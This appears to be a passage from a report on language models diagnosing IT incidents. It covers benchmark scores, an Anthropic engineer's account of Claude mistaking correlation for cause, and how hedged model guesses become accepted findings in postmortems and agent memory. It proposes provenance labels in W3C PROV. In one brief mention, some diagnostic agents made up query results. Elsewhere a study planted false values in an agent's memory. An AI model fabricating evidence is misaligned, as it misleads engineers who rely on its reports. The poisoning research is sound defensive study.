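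Newer models have been tested on a different benchmark, *ITBench-AA* (2026), which Artificial Analysis developed with IBM. It has 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The agent can search the saved logs, metrics, traces and alerts, and must list every component that independently caused the incident. It scores zero if it misses any of them; otherwise, its score is the share of listed components that are correct. For example, if the payments service were the only cause, an agent that listed both it and a healthy database would score 0.5.

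When Artificial Analysis launched its *ITBench-AA Benchmark* in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%. Since no run can score more than 100%, at most 56.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs can have been completely right. In the remaining runs, at least 43.8% of the total, it missed a cause or blamed something that was not one.

Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. According to Artificial Analysis, models that investigated too much tended to list symptoms as causes. They also blamed the mechanisms that the testers had used to break the system, a mistake that is unlikely in an ordinary outage.

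The most favourable results come from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* by Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who compared programs for connecting a model to data from 90 incidents. The incidents came from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and ITBench. Some of the programs were very simple: a single model call with a package of evidence, an agent that could write database queries, or the general-purpose coding agent Codex. With these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ranked a true faulty component first in 74% to 87% of cases. Random ranking would have done so in 5.5%.

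The researchers also tested five published diagnostic agents whose designers had fixed more of the investigation in advance. On three mid-tier models, these agents scored 16% to 53%, while the simple programs scored 65% to 77%. One reason is that a fixed procedure can skip the decisive evidence. For example, an agent called FoA chooses from a set of written procedures, and if the one it picks has no step for reading logs, it never reads them. It could then miss the certificate line in the payment example, no matter how good the model was.

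In one test case, an inventory service was refusing connections from a shopping cart service, and users saw errors on the website. The cart's log had 43 refused connections before the incident and 609 during it. GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier model, received those counts in its single package of evidence. It cited them and correctly identified the inventory service as the cause.

These results are impressive and leave little doubt that current models can diagnose many faults when they have the evidence. But the 87% comes from unusually clean cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 candidates and kept 348, from which they chose the 90. They excluded 56 because neither a judge model nor an automatic check could find any trace of the fault in the data, and another 69 because the system looked abnormal before the fault. These exclusions make sense for comparing methods, but on-call engineers get those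 incidents too. Using a model as one of the screens may also have favoured cases that models can solve. Every model also received the time of the incident, a list of possible culprits and data from a normal period for comparison.

The scoring is also lenient, because the model only has to name the right component. In the payment failure, the faulty component would probably be the payments service, whose certificate had expired. A diagnosis that attributed the failure to the 14:05 deployment would also name the payments service, so it would be scored as fully correct even though it would lead the engineer to roll back a working version.

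OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to OpenRCA, tests for part of this problem by recording how each fault spread through the system. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), another study of diagnostic agents, reports OpenRCA 2.0's headline result as a 76.0% rate for identifying a correct service, but only 61.5% for following a verified path from the fault to the symptoms. If both figures are shares of all runs, about one in five correct answers lacked a sound explanation. *DataTrace* (2026) also cites OpenRCA 2.0 as finding that a large share of correct identifications were not properly grounded in the evidence.

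An engineer might not mind a lucky guess if it ends the outage. The guess is more of a problem when it goes into a post-incident report as the explanation and other people use it to decide what to change.

### Mistaking correlation for cause at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers use Claude to investigate Claude's own outages. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk given at the QCon conference in London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie of Anthropic's reliability team describes a mistake that Claude kept making.

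The mistake concerns the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each token it writes. When the cache breaks, the servers suddenly have to reprocess a lot of prompts. On the team's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors appear, and later the two fall together.

Claude would conclude from such a graph that demand had risen and the team needed more servers, but the broken cache was causing the extra work. Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He found that adding a note to its standing instructions helped with this fault, but Claude kept confusing correlation with cause in other situations.

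The payment example contains a similar error. Palcuie admits that people make it too, but an engineer who has been through several cache failures will at least consider the cache.

Palcuie also describes a case where Claude did better than he would have. On New Year's Eve, with few staff at work, errors began to climb on Claude Opus 4.5. Claude queried the last hour of errors and traced them to code for processing images. It then found that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests, and roughly 4,000 similar accounts had signed up in the same period. Most of those had not yet sent anything. Claude told him to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed it as a software bug.

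The two cases are fairly consistent. In the fraud case, Claude ran a series of queries, and each result could have changed what it did next. In the cache case, it inferred a cause directly from a graph. Palcuie calls models "superhuman" at gathering signals but doesn't trust them to decide what the signals mean.

His account is one person's experience, with no count of how often Claude was right, and it predates the GPT-6 models that Bi and colleagues tested. But he works for the company that sells Claude, so he has little reason to play down its abilities. He is also sceptical of diagnosis benchmarks, some of which present a neatly packaged problem, unlike what an on-call engineer faces.

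Palcuie says that when Claude drafts a postmortem, it jumps to a single root cause, although outages usually have several contributing factors. It lacks background information, such as why a team never tested its backup database. In Bi and colleagues' test, 87 of the 90 cases have exactly one labelled cause, so a model can score very well and still write the single-cause postmortems that Palcuie has to correct.

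### The results side by side

The rates below are the shares of answers that each study counted as correct. The first row is included for comparison and covers a summarising task, using the security tickets from Kramer and colleagues' study at Google. Differences between rows cannot be attributed to the models alone, because the inputs and scoring rules also differ. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that when a benchmark combines several applications into one score, a method can lead on that score without leading on every application, so a company cannot assume that the winner will do best on its own system.

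| Task | Model | Input | Denominator | Rate correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues: summarise a security ticket | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ticket without its final summary | 75 drafts | 36% needed no factual correction |
| Tran and colleagues: name the cause | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B, distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Title and short summary, cause removed | 375 predictions | 26% |
| Tran and colleagues: propose a mitigation | Same three models | Same text | 375 predictions | 26% |
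| Riddell and colleagues: name component and fault type in three guesses | Qwen 3 32B | Filtered alerts and system map | 152 faults in MicroSS | 36% |
| Riddell and colleagues: same task | Qwen 3 32B | Filtered alerts and system map | 148 faults in Online Boutique | 9% |
| LLM Stats: match every element of the cause in OpenRCA | Claude Opus 4.6 | Logs, metrics and traces | 335 failures | 35% |
| Artificial Analysis: list all the causes and nothing else | GPT-5.6 Sol | Saved snapshot of the incident | 59 incidents, three runs each | At most 56% |
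| Bi and colleagues: put a faulty component first | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Telemetry, time of incident and list of candidates | 90 screened incidents | 74–87% |

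## How a generated guess comes to be treated as a finding

A wrong diagnosis does little harm while everyone knows it is a guess, because an engineer tests it, sees that it fails and tries something else. The trouble starts when people or software copy the guess into other texts without the words that marked it as one. This can happen even if nobody lies or is especially careless.

### One guess in six texts

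Suppose the model in the payment example writes a more cautious message this time. At 14:22 it posts in the incident channel that the 14:05 deployment probably caused the failures and that it could not read the connection logs. The on-call engineer starts a rollback, which is a reasonable thing to try.

Rolling back can't fix an expired certificate, so payments should keep failing, which would normally show that the guess was wrong. But if a scheduled job happens to renew the certificate at 14:44, two minutes after the rollback ends, payments recover and everyone watching the graph thinks the rollback worked.

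| Text | Wording | What is lost | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message, 14:22 | The 14:05 deployment probably caused the failures. Connection logs unavailable. | Nothing yet | The on-call engineer, by opening the connection logs |
| Channel summary, 14:26 | Payments failing since 14:10 because of the 14:05 deployment. | "Probably", and the missing logs | The on-call engineer, who has little reason to read a summary meant for newcomers |
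| Ticket, "root cause" field, 14:28 | Deployment, 14:05 | That a model proposed the cause, and that nobody has checked it | Whoever fills in or closes the ticket |
| Status update, 14:30 | We have found the cause and are reversing a recent change. | Which change, and any way to check it | The card processor, whose own logs show an expired certificate |
| Post-incident report, next day | A faulty deployment caused a 34-minute payment outage. Rolling back resolved it. | The certificate renewal at 14:44 | The developers, when they look for a fault in a version that works |
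| Past incident, retrieved three months later | Similar outage: caused by a deployment, fixed by a rollback. | Everything except the cause and the fix | Anyone who goes back to the old logs, if they still exist |

The people who could catch the mistake mostly don't read the text that contains it. The on-call engineer knows that the logs were missing, but the summary goes to people who joined later. The developers probably have the best chance of catching it, since they will search the new version for a bug and not find one. They might then reopen the question, or close the ticket with a promise to test more before each deployment.

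Nobody looks into why the certificate expired. When it expires again three months later, the next model finds the old report and suggests another rollback.

### Where the hedge goes

Language models quickly drop hedges when they pass information on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a version of the telephone game with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave it a 195-word news article and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then gave its output to a fresh copy of the model with the same request, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges.

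On average, about nine of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Half of the hedges were gone after one step, while the claims they qualified tended to remain. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader restored almost nothing.

The article contained only two hedges, so that result is weak evidence on its own. But the researchers also tested texts that differed in how certain they sounded, and these moved towards the same moderate level of confidence. If incident messages behave the same way, a wild guess and a confirmed finding will sound about equally certain after a few handoffs.

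For an experiment closer to office work, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated company workflows in which agents with different roles pass work to one another. In one workflow, 137 of 146 summaries (94%) omitted a manager's hedge at the first handoff. The researchers also saw a claim of approval develop over several handoffs, although nobody had given approval.

Models may drop qualifications more often than people do. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared model-written summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that people had written for a medical journal. The odds of a conclusion broader than the evidence supported were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, are old now, and it isn't clear how much newer ones have improved.

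A form can also remove a hedge, even when no model is involved. If the "root cause" field takes only a short phrase, an engineer who is 55% sure and one who has found the broken line of code will both enter "deployment". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem between agents, where very different degrees of uncertainty can lead to the same output and the next agent receives only that output.

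The postmortem tools described earlier have this weakness. The sample response in Datadog's *Get an AI generated incident postmortem* consists of plain text fields, and its executive summary begins "A database failover caused a 30-minute service outage". None of the six fields in Datadog's template is for recording the basis for that claim.

The company incident.io, which sells incident-management software, takes more care inside its own product. According to *Trust and safety*, a page of its documentation, the software shows a confidence level beside each hypothesis and keeps the theories it has rejected. But the final report contains only the findings that weren't rejected, according to *How investigations work*, so a reader has to open the full record to see what else was considered. The confidence level also doesn't help a customer who sees only a sentence pasted from the incident.io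 screen.

### Amazon CloudWatch as a documented case

Amazon CloudWatch is the monitoring service of Amazon's cloud. In October 2025 it gained a feature that writes post-incident reports "in minutes", according to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch introduces interactive incident reporting* (2025). AWS has published the procedure in enough detail to follow a guess through it. AWS's *View and continue an open investigation* covers the investigation, and AWS's *Generate incident reports* covers the report:

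1. The tool scans telemetry and lists suggestions. Some are observations, such as a graph of rising errors, and others are hypotheses about the cause.
2. A person chooses Accept or Discard for each suggestion. An accepted one moves to a feed of findings, and the tool uses it to decide where to look next.
3. After accepting at least one hypothesis, the person can ask for an incident report. The tool then extracts "AI-derived facts" and sorts them into categories such as impact and root cause.
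4. The person reviews the facts and can add to them or edit them.
5. The tool writes the report. It draws on everything gathered in the investigation, with the facts as key reference points.

AWS's descriptions of AI-derived facts are hard to reconcile. *Understanding AI-derived facts in incident reports* defines them as information the system considers "objectively true or highly probable", but then advises users to treat them as "highly informed starting points for investigation rather than definitive conclusions". The instructions for generating a report add that an accepted hypothesis "doesn't need to be 100% accurate".

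Each of these statements is sensible for a draft, because engineers shouldn't have to prove a hypothesis before the tool can help them write about it. But most people who read the word "fact" in a report won't have read the definition, and a report with many "highly probable" facts can easily contain a false one.

The report can also draw a false conclusion from accurate facts. AWS's example of a fact is that a database ran out of connections eight minutes before an incident, which anyone with the metrics can check. The equivalent for the payment failure would be that a deployment preceded the first errors by five minutes. This is true, but the hypothesis that the deployment caused the errors is false. AWS's *Generate a report from an investigation* says that the tool bases its root cause analysis on accepted hypotheses, so accepting this one with a single click can put the guess in the most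 important section of the report.

Clicking to accept a hypothesis shows only that someone with access to the investigation chose to bring it into the feed. The tool has a "Show reasoning" button, but AWS doesn't describe any requirement to press it, query a log or consider another cause before accepting. AWS's advice on which hypotheses to accept also varies: the criterion is "relevant" in the report instructions and "useful" in the guide to using the tool in Slack. In a walkthrough on AWS's news blog, the writer accepts a hypothesis about an overloaded database table because it "makes sense".

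A false hypothesis can be relevant, useful and sensible, as the deployment theory was at 14:22. An engineer might accept it just to have the tool look at the deployment more closely. The feed would then contain the same entry as if the engineer had endorsed the theory, and AWS's *Incident report terminology* calls this feed "the primary record of the investigation's progress and findings".

It may not be clear who accepted the hypothesis. In Slack, channel members can see who pressed the button, but in the CloudWatch console, attributing suggestions to individual users depends on an identity service that AWS describes as optional.

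Accepting a hypothesis also affects the investigation before anyone writes a report. The tool uses the accepted hypothesis to direct further scanning and suggests actions based on it being correct. If the hypothesis blames a deployment, for example, the tool may find more evidence about that deployment partly because someone directed it to look there.

AWS acknowledges that the tool struggles to tell correlation from causation and can miss causes outside AWS's telemetry, such as a fault at a third-party service. Users can open the evidence behind each fact and the history of its changes. AWS says people should verify facts, particularly before critical decisions, but it describes no point at which a person must approve each one.

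AWS recommends correcting a fact by adding new text for the model to analyse, and treats direct editing as a last resort because it could make the facts inconsistent with the timeline. An automatic "report assessment" then looks for gaps in the data, not for false claims. Once the investigation ends, nobody can add or edit facts. An engineer who discovers the expired certificate a week later would probably have to restart the investigation, and any copies of the report pasted into other systems would still list the deployment as the cause.

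None of this shows that CloudWatch reports are often wrong. There seem to be no public figures on their accuracy or on how often people open the evidence before pressing Accept.

### Why people accept the text

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. Researchers studied it in aviation long before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises their findings that people overlooked problems an automated system had failed to flag (errors of omission) and acted on its advice when the advice was wrong (errors of commission). In the payment example, not looking at the certificate is an error of omission, and rolling back a working version is an error of commission.

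Psychologists have mostly explained automation bias as a problem of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They concluded that people have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling. An engineer with three dashboards open and a manager asking for news has very little attention left to check a diagnosis that already looks finished.

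**Fluent and specific wording.** Good writing makes a text more believable even when it contains less information. Ghafouri and Ferrara had people read either an original text or a version that had passed through 100 steps in their relay experiments. Readers found the relayed versions more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts correctly. An engineer might likewise judge an incident summary by how clear it is and have no way to see what has been lost.

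Knowing about the problem doesn't necessarily help. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants missed some errors in a chatbot's answers even though they had relevant backgrounds and knew the purpose of the experiment. They trusted fluent, extensive answers more, even when the facts were unreliable.

Clearer text also doesn't reliably lead to better repairs. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested Python error messages that a language model had rewritten. Programmers preferred them to the standard messages but did not reliably fix more of the bugs. In an older experiment, *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without a model solved more debugging tasks correctly, and fewer incorrectly, than those with one. Some of those with a model got stuck in "hallucination loops", following one piece of wrong advice after another. Models have become much better at debugging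 since then, so the result might well be different today, but the loops could still happen whenever a model gives wrong advice that sounds certain.

A diagnosis can also seem safer than it is because it doesn't recommend any action. *ARGUS* (2026) reports interviews with six engineers about an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes. One engineer would have trusted it fully if it didn't recommend fixes, because "it would only be telling me what is happening". But describing what is happening often involves inference. Another engineer described a real incident in which the agent correctly reported that a job had failed because the system couldn't fetch a program image. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image, but the agent had no access to the system where that rule was. Someone who relied on the agent's report alone would not have known why the image was missing.

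Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even after adjusting it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates with and without predictions from an AI system. Their answers shifted moderately towards the predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. The system was not a language model, but incident tools create the same situation. In *Investigations now available, powered by Nexus* (2026), incident.io advertised that its investigating agent posts a root cause hypothesis in the channel "before anyone's started digging". This can save minutes when the hypothesis is right, but when it's wrong, responders have no earlier idea to compare it with.

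Experience seems to help people question a generated guess. Palcuie has seen enough cache failures to doubt Claude when it blames rising demand, but expects that a new team member would "immediately be swayed". In the pathology experiment, people who reported more professional experience relied less on the system.

The pathologists anchored more strongly when they were short of time. Effort matters even without a deadline. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

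During an outage, time spent checking a guess can delay the fix. If the rollback takes two minutes and reading the connection logs takes ten, trying the rollback first is probably right. The mistake comes afterwards, when the team has time to read the logs but feels no need to because payments are working again.

Explanations don't always stop people from treating a guess as a finding. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, except when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to a log line makes it easy to check that the line exists, but it is much harder to check that no other log contains a better explanation.

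**Agreement between copies.** By the next day, the deployment theory is in the channel summary, the ticket, the status update and the draft report. A manager who reads all four might reasonably think four people had reached the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues list this among the risks of multi-agent work as "false corroboration from shared provenance".

Repeating a conclusion across documents can mislead readers because the copies add no evidence. Suppose the deployment has a 50% chance of being the cause, and an investigator blames it 80% of the time when it is the cause and 20% of the time when it isn't. If one investigator blames the deployment, the chance that it is the cause rises to 80%. If four investigators blame it independently, the chance rises to more than 99%, because each conclusion multiplies the odds by four. If four documents repeat one investigator's conclusion, the chance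 stays at 80%.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. When studies did find bias in experts doing their real tasks, it was much weaker.

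Training or motivation may explain some of this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave West Point cadets and members of the public an identification task with advice from an AI system. When the advice was wrong on an easy item, the modelled chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

On-call engineers are experts doing their own jobs, so laboratory results from online workers probably overstate how easily a model can fool these engineers. That reasoning doesn't apply to everyone who reads the later texts. A support manager writing a status update may know nothing about certificates, and even an expert who opens the post-incident report three months later won't see the "probably" that would have signalled a guess.

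### How a report becomes a precedent

Many tools now look up past incidents when a new one starts. *Past incidents*, another page of incident.io's documentation, describes how the software compares the current incident with a company's whole history by symptoms, systems and the shape of the failure. The software then uses the root cause and the successful fix from each match in its new hypothesis. Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, has an agent that saves new findings from an investigation to memory for use in later investigations.

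This is a good idea when the old findings are right, since the same faults do recur. incident.io warns that a resemblance is "a pattern to test, not a conclusion", and its software looks for supporting evidence in code and telemetry. But testing can fail to expose a wrong precedent. The second payment failure resembles the first because an expired certificate caused both. If the team also deployed something that afternoon, which is likely at a company that deploys several times a day, the old report will seem to fit.

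*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents that keep a memory of their own work closely follow the past examples they retrieve, so mistakes in old records carry over into new tasks. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of an agent that plans routes for a self-driving car, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted false values in an agent's memory during long conversations and later asked questions that depended on them. The false values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with a harmless edit, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the false record. By the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values were still in memory.

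The model was also poor at diagnosing these mistakes. Without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases. When told that its answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered, because the record it cited seemed to support the answer. An engineer who checks a new diagnosis against the old post-incident report could be misled in the same way, because the citation is real and the report does name a deployment as the cause. The experiment covered only 20 scenes and one mid-sized open-weight model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to incident tools.

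Luck can make a bad lesson look like a good one, as it did when the certificate job finished just after the rollback. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reviews several studies of agents that store accidental successes and reuse them. A lesson can also become too general. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) lists, as one kind of harmful memory, those that turn a wrong diagnosis from one failed run into a general rule. For example, an agent might conclude from the payment report that deployments to the payments service tend to break card processing, and then apply that rule to very different incidents.

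There seems to be no public account of anyone tracing a model's guess about a real incident into a published report and then into a later diagnosis. That may be partly because such a case would be hard to spot. A company would have to discover the true cause of the old incident and then work out which later diagnoses had relied on the false one. Two accounts from practitioners document parts of this process.

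Palcuie strongly urges colleagues to review postmortems drafted by Claude before sharing them. When unreviewed ones spread through a company, he says, "there's a loss of truth that happens, and I've seen it", but he gives no details. His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do note wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a postmortem as official until people have dealt with all the notes. He also warns against feeding unchecked postmortems back to a model.

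*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, by Somarouthu, describes an agent used by the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The agent carries out about 250 investigations a month and stores engineers' corrections for use in every future session. For a while, the software that captured these corrections saved whatever text was pending when a session ended. When sessions were interrupted, the software saved raw ticket comments as corrections, and the agent treated them as operational knowledge in later sessions. Separately, one outdated line in a reference document led the agent to put the same mistake into several tickets before a person caught it.

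Both cases show unchecked text becoming an instruction for later investigations, though neither began with a model's guess about a root cause. The team now checks the format of each entry before saving it and prunes the collection every night. The format check would stop a stray ticket comment but not a correctly formatted false lesson. To catch false lessons, the team relies on people to review what the agent learns and, when a session goes wrong, to find and fix the document that misled the agent.

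Fixing the source takes more work than correcting the agent in conversation, but is probably worth it. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced how errors spread from one turn to the next in models with long-term memory. Repairing the memory stopped more of the spread than repairing only the questions and feedback that an error had affected, and repairing both removed nearly all of it. An engineer who discovers the expired certificate during the second outage should therefore tell the agent and then correct the first report.

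## Labels that record where a statement came from and who checked it

In the payment example, a channel summary omitted the word "probably" four minutes after the model wrote it, and later readers had no other sign that the deployment theory was a guess. A provenance label is attached to a statement and records what produced it, from which inputs, and when. If the theory had kept such a label, anyone reading the ticket could have seen that a model proposed the cause and that nobody had checked it.

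### What a label contains

A useful label for the model's 14:22 message might look like this:

| Part | Entry | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Diagnostic agent, with model name and version | Find other statements from the same version if it proves unreliable |
| Inputs | Prompt, deployment record, error rate by minute; connection logs unavailable | See what the model did not have |
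| Time | 14:22 | Look for newer evidence |
| Evidence links | Deployment record for 14:05, error graph from 14:10 | Open the evidence |
| Verification state | Unchecked | Treat the statement as a guess |
| Checker | Nobody yet | Know whom to ask, once there is a name |

The prompt counts as an input because it can suggest the answer. If the engineer asks why payments have been failing since the deployment, a reply that names the deployment as the cause partly repeats the question.

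The time of a source message matters because people correct themselves during an incident. Datadog's engineers found that a model drafting postmortems sometimes relied on an early message, such as one saying that all regions were affected, when a later message had narrowed the damage to customers connected to US West. A link to the early message would have led to a genuine message, and only the times would have shown that it was out of date.

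The verification state has four values. "Unchecked" means that nobody has reviewed the statement. "Linked to evidence" means that the statement cites a log line or query result, which may not support it. "Confirmed" means that a check found the statement true, and "rejected" means that a check found it false.

A check applies only to the wording that the checker saw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on running AI systems that write software, ties each verdict to the version of the item under test, the version of the checking tool and the environment in which it ran. An incident label can similarly store the exact sentence that the engineer confirmed.

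Ideally the model does not write its own label. Some of Riddell and colleagues' agents made up query results, and an agent that does this could also list a log it never opened among its inputs.

### Origin and truth

Who wrote a statement and whether anyone has checked it are separate questions, and every combination can occur in one incident:

| | Unchecked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | "I think it's the database," typed at 14:13 | "The certificate expired at 14:10," after the engineer has read the log |
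| A model wrote it | "The 14:05 deployment caused the failures" | "Payments began to fail at 14:10," after the engineer has opened the graph |

An "AI-generated" badge distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) says that a source label provides no evidence about the item itself and instead "supplies a category." Some names, such as CloudWatch's "AI-derived facts", make the distinction even less clear.

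Knowing whether a person or a model wrote a statement does help a reader if one is known to make more mistakes. The model was less accurate than people in Google's test but more accurate than people in Airbnb's. A company would therefore need its own error rates before it could treat "a model wrote this" as a warning, but it can act on "nobody has checked this" without them.

### Labelling a document, a field or a claim

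Labelling a whole document takes little effort. Datadog's postmortems, for example, have one status (Draft, In Review or Completed) and one owner. The status shows whether the team has finished, but a "Completed" report can contain 30 statements, and the same status covers a start time that three people checked and a cause that nobody checked.

A label on a single field is more precise than one on the whole record. It can show that a model filled in "root cause" and a person filled in "severity". It fails when one field holds several claims, such as a cause and a list of affected customers.

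Labelling each claim gives the most information but takes the most work, because someone has to split the text into claims. A page with a tag after every sentence is also tiring to read. These labels are the easiest to break, because merging two sentences leaves it unclear which label applies. Jarmak advises putting provenance where review happens and testing whether it survives review and integration. For most incident reports, a reasonable compromise would be to label the cause, the impact and the fix separately, since other people are likely to reuse them, and to use one label per field for the rest.

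### The payment example in W3C PROV

Teams that want their tools to exchange labels need a common format. W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, sets technical standards for the web, and W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a general model for describing provenance. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chat message or an idea.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities, as when someone runs a query or edits a report.
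- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

Relations connect them. Usage means that an activity began to use an entity, and generation means that an activity finished producing one. Derivation means that someone or something transformed, updated or built on one entity to make another. Attribution ascribes an entity to an agent. In PROV's own notation, with an invented date and model version, the deployment theory looks like this:

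```
entity(deployRecord)
entity(errorGraph)
agent(model, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:version="4.1"])
activity(diagnosis, 2026-12-01T14:20:00, 2026-12-01T14:22:00)
used(diagnosis, deployRecord)
used(diagnosis, errorGraph)

entity(cause1, [ex:text="The 14:05 deployment probably
                         caused the failures"])
wasGeneratedBy(cause1, diagnosis, 2026-12-01T14:22:00)
wasDerivedFrom(cause1, deployRecord)
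wasDerivedFrom(cause1, errorGraph)
wasAttributedTo(cause1, model)

entity(ticketCause, [ex:text="Deployment, 14:05"])
wasDerivedFrom(ticketCause, cause1)
```

A reader can start at the ticket field and follow the last line back to the model's message, then to the two records it was based on. The connection log does not appear because the model never read it. PROV has no relation for evidence that an activity did not have, so the tool would have to add its own attribute, such as `ex:unavailable`.

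A process can use an entity without deriving anything from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a log can list every record that an agent opened without showing which ones shaped the conclusion. A conclusion can also be derived from a record that does not support it. The deployment record is accurate and influenced the theory, but the theory is false.

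PROV has no verification state either. The quick solution is to add `ex:state="unchecked"` to the claim and change it later, but that erases the history. A better one is to record the check as an activity with a result. Suppose that an engineer called Tom reads the logs the next morning and finds the expired certificate:

```
agent(tom, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
activity(check1, 2026-12-02T10:00:00, 2026-12-02T10:15:00)
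used(check1, cause1)
entity(verdict1, [ex:state="rejected"])
wasGeneratedBy(verdict1, check1, 2026-12-02T10:15:00)
wasDerivedFrom(verdict1, cause1)
wasAttributedTo(verdict1, tom)
```

The original claim stays unchanged, and anyone can see who rejected it and when. PROV can also record where a label came from. It treats a group of descriptions, called a bundle, as an entity with its own author, so a reader can tell a label that logging software recorded from one that the model wrote about itself.

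*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to AI agents, with new types for tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. A wrapper around each model call records the prompt, the response, the model's name and its settings, so the record doesn't depend on the model's own account. The paper applied this to a metal 3D printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a model chooses how to print each layer and each choice feeds into the next. A bad choice can spread through thousands of layers, and a query of the records can trace which later outputs a given model response affected. For the payment failure, the same query would find every ticket and report derived from the deployment theory.

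Software other than language models also needs such records. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that classifiers and similar systems have no prompts, but their decisions still depend on their version, preprocessing and the rules around them. The same applies to the search step that chooses the model's input in incident tools. If that step missed the certificate line, a record of the model call alone would not explain why.

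### A rule for combined text

A summary combines claims that people may have checked to different degrees. A simple rule is that it takes the weakest verification state among the claims it relies on. With the states in the order rejected < unchecked < linked to evidence < confirmed, this is

state(summary) = min(state(claim 1), …, state(claim n)).

The reason is that a summary asserting several claims is true only if all of them are true, so it cannot be safer than its shakiest part. Suppose that the record of the payment failure holds four claims at 14:30:

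| | Claim | State |
|---|---|---|
| A | Payments began to fail at 14:10. | Confirmed by Tom, from the error graph |
| B | A new version went live at 14:05. | Confirmed by Tom, from the deployment record |
| C | The failures affected 1,200 customers. | Linked to a query result |
| D | The deployment caused the failures. | Unchecked |

The summary "Payments have been failing since 14:10, affecting 1,200 customers" relies on A and C, so its state is "linked to evidence". The longer summary "A deployment at 14:05 has caused payments to fail since 14:10, affecting 1,200 customers" relies on all four claims, and its state is "unchecked" because of D.

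**After an edit.** At 14:35 someone changes 1,200 to 1,400 in claim C without linking a new query. The old link supports the old number, so the new claim starts as "unchecked". In PROV, the new claim is a new entity and a revision of the old one. Jarmak describes the same practice for code, where a correction gets a new identity and never inherits a verdict on the earlier version. Both summaries still contain the old number, so the software should mark them as out of date. If the software rewrites the short summary with the new number, that summary also becomes "unchecked".

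The next morning Tom rejects claim D. Everything that asserts D becomes "rejected", including the longer summary, the ticket field, the status update and the post-incident report. The short summary keeps its state because it doesn't rely on D. A single label on the whole record could not have distinguished the two summaries. A sentence such as "Tom ruled out the deployment" also keeps its state, because it asserts only that Tom rejected D.

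The rule gives the best state a summary can have, but its actual state may be worse. A model can misstate a confirmed claim while shortening it, so someone still has to compare the new wording with the old. The rule also doesn't cover what a summary implies. "Payments began to fail at 14:10, five minutes after a deployment" relies only on A and B, both confirmed, but most readers will take it to mean that the deployment caused the failures.

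Long documents are unlikely to count as confirmed under this rule. If each of ten claims independently has an 80% chance of being confirmed, the chance that the whole report counts as confirmed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Teams would soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on nine reports out of ten. Showing the state of each important claim is more useful, with the combined state kept for short texts that are sent on their own, such as status updates.

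### How labels get lost

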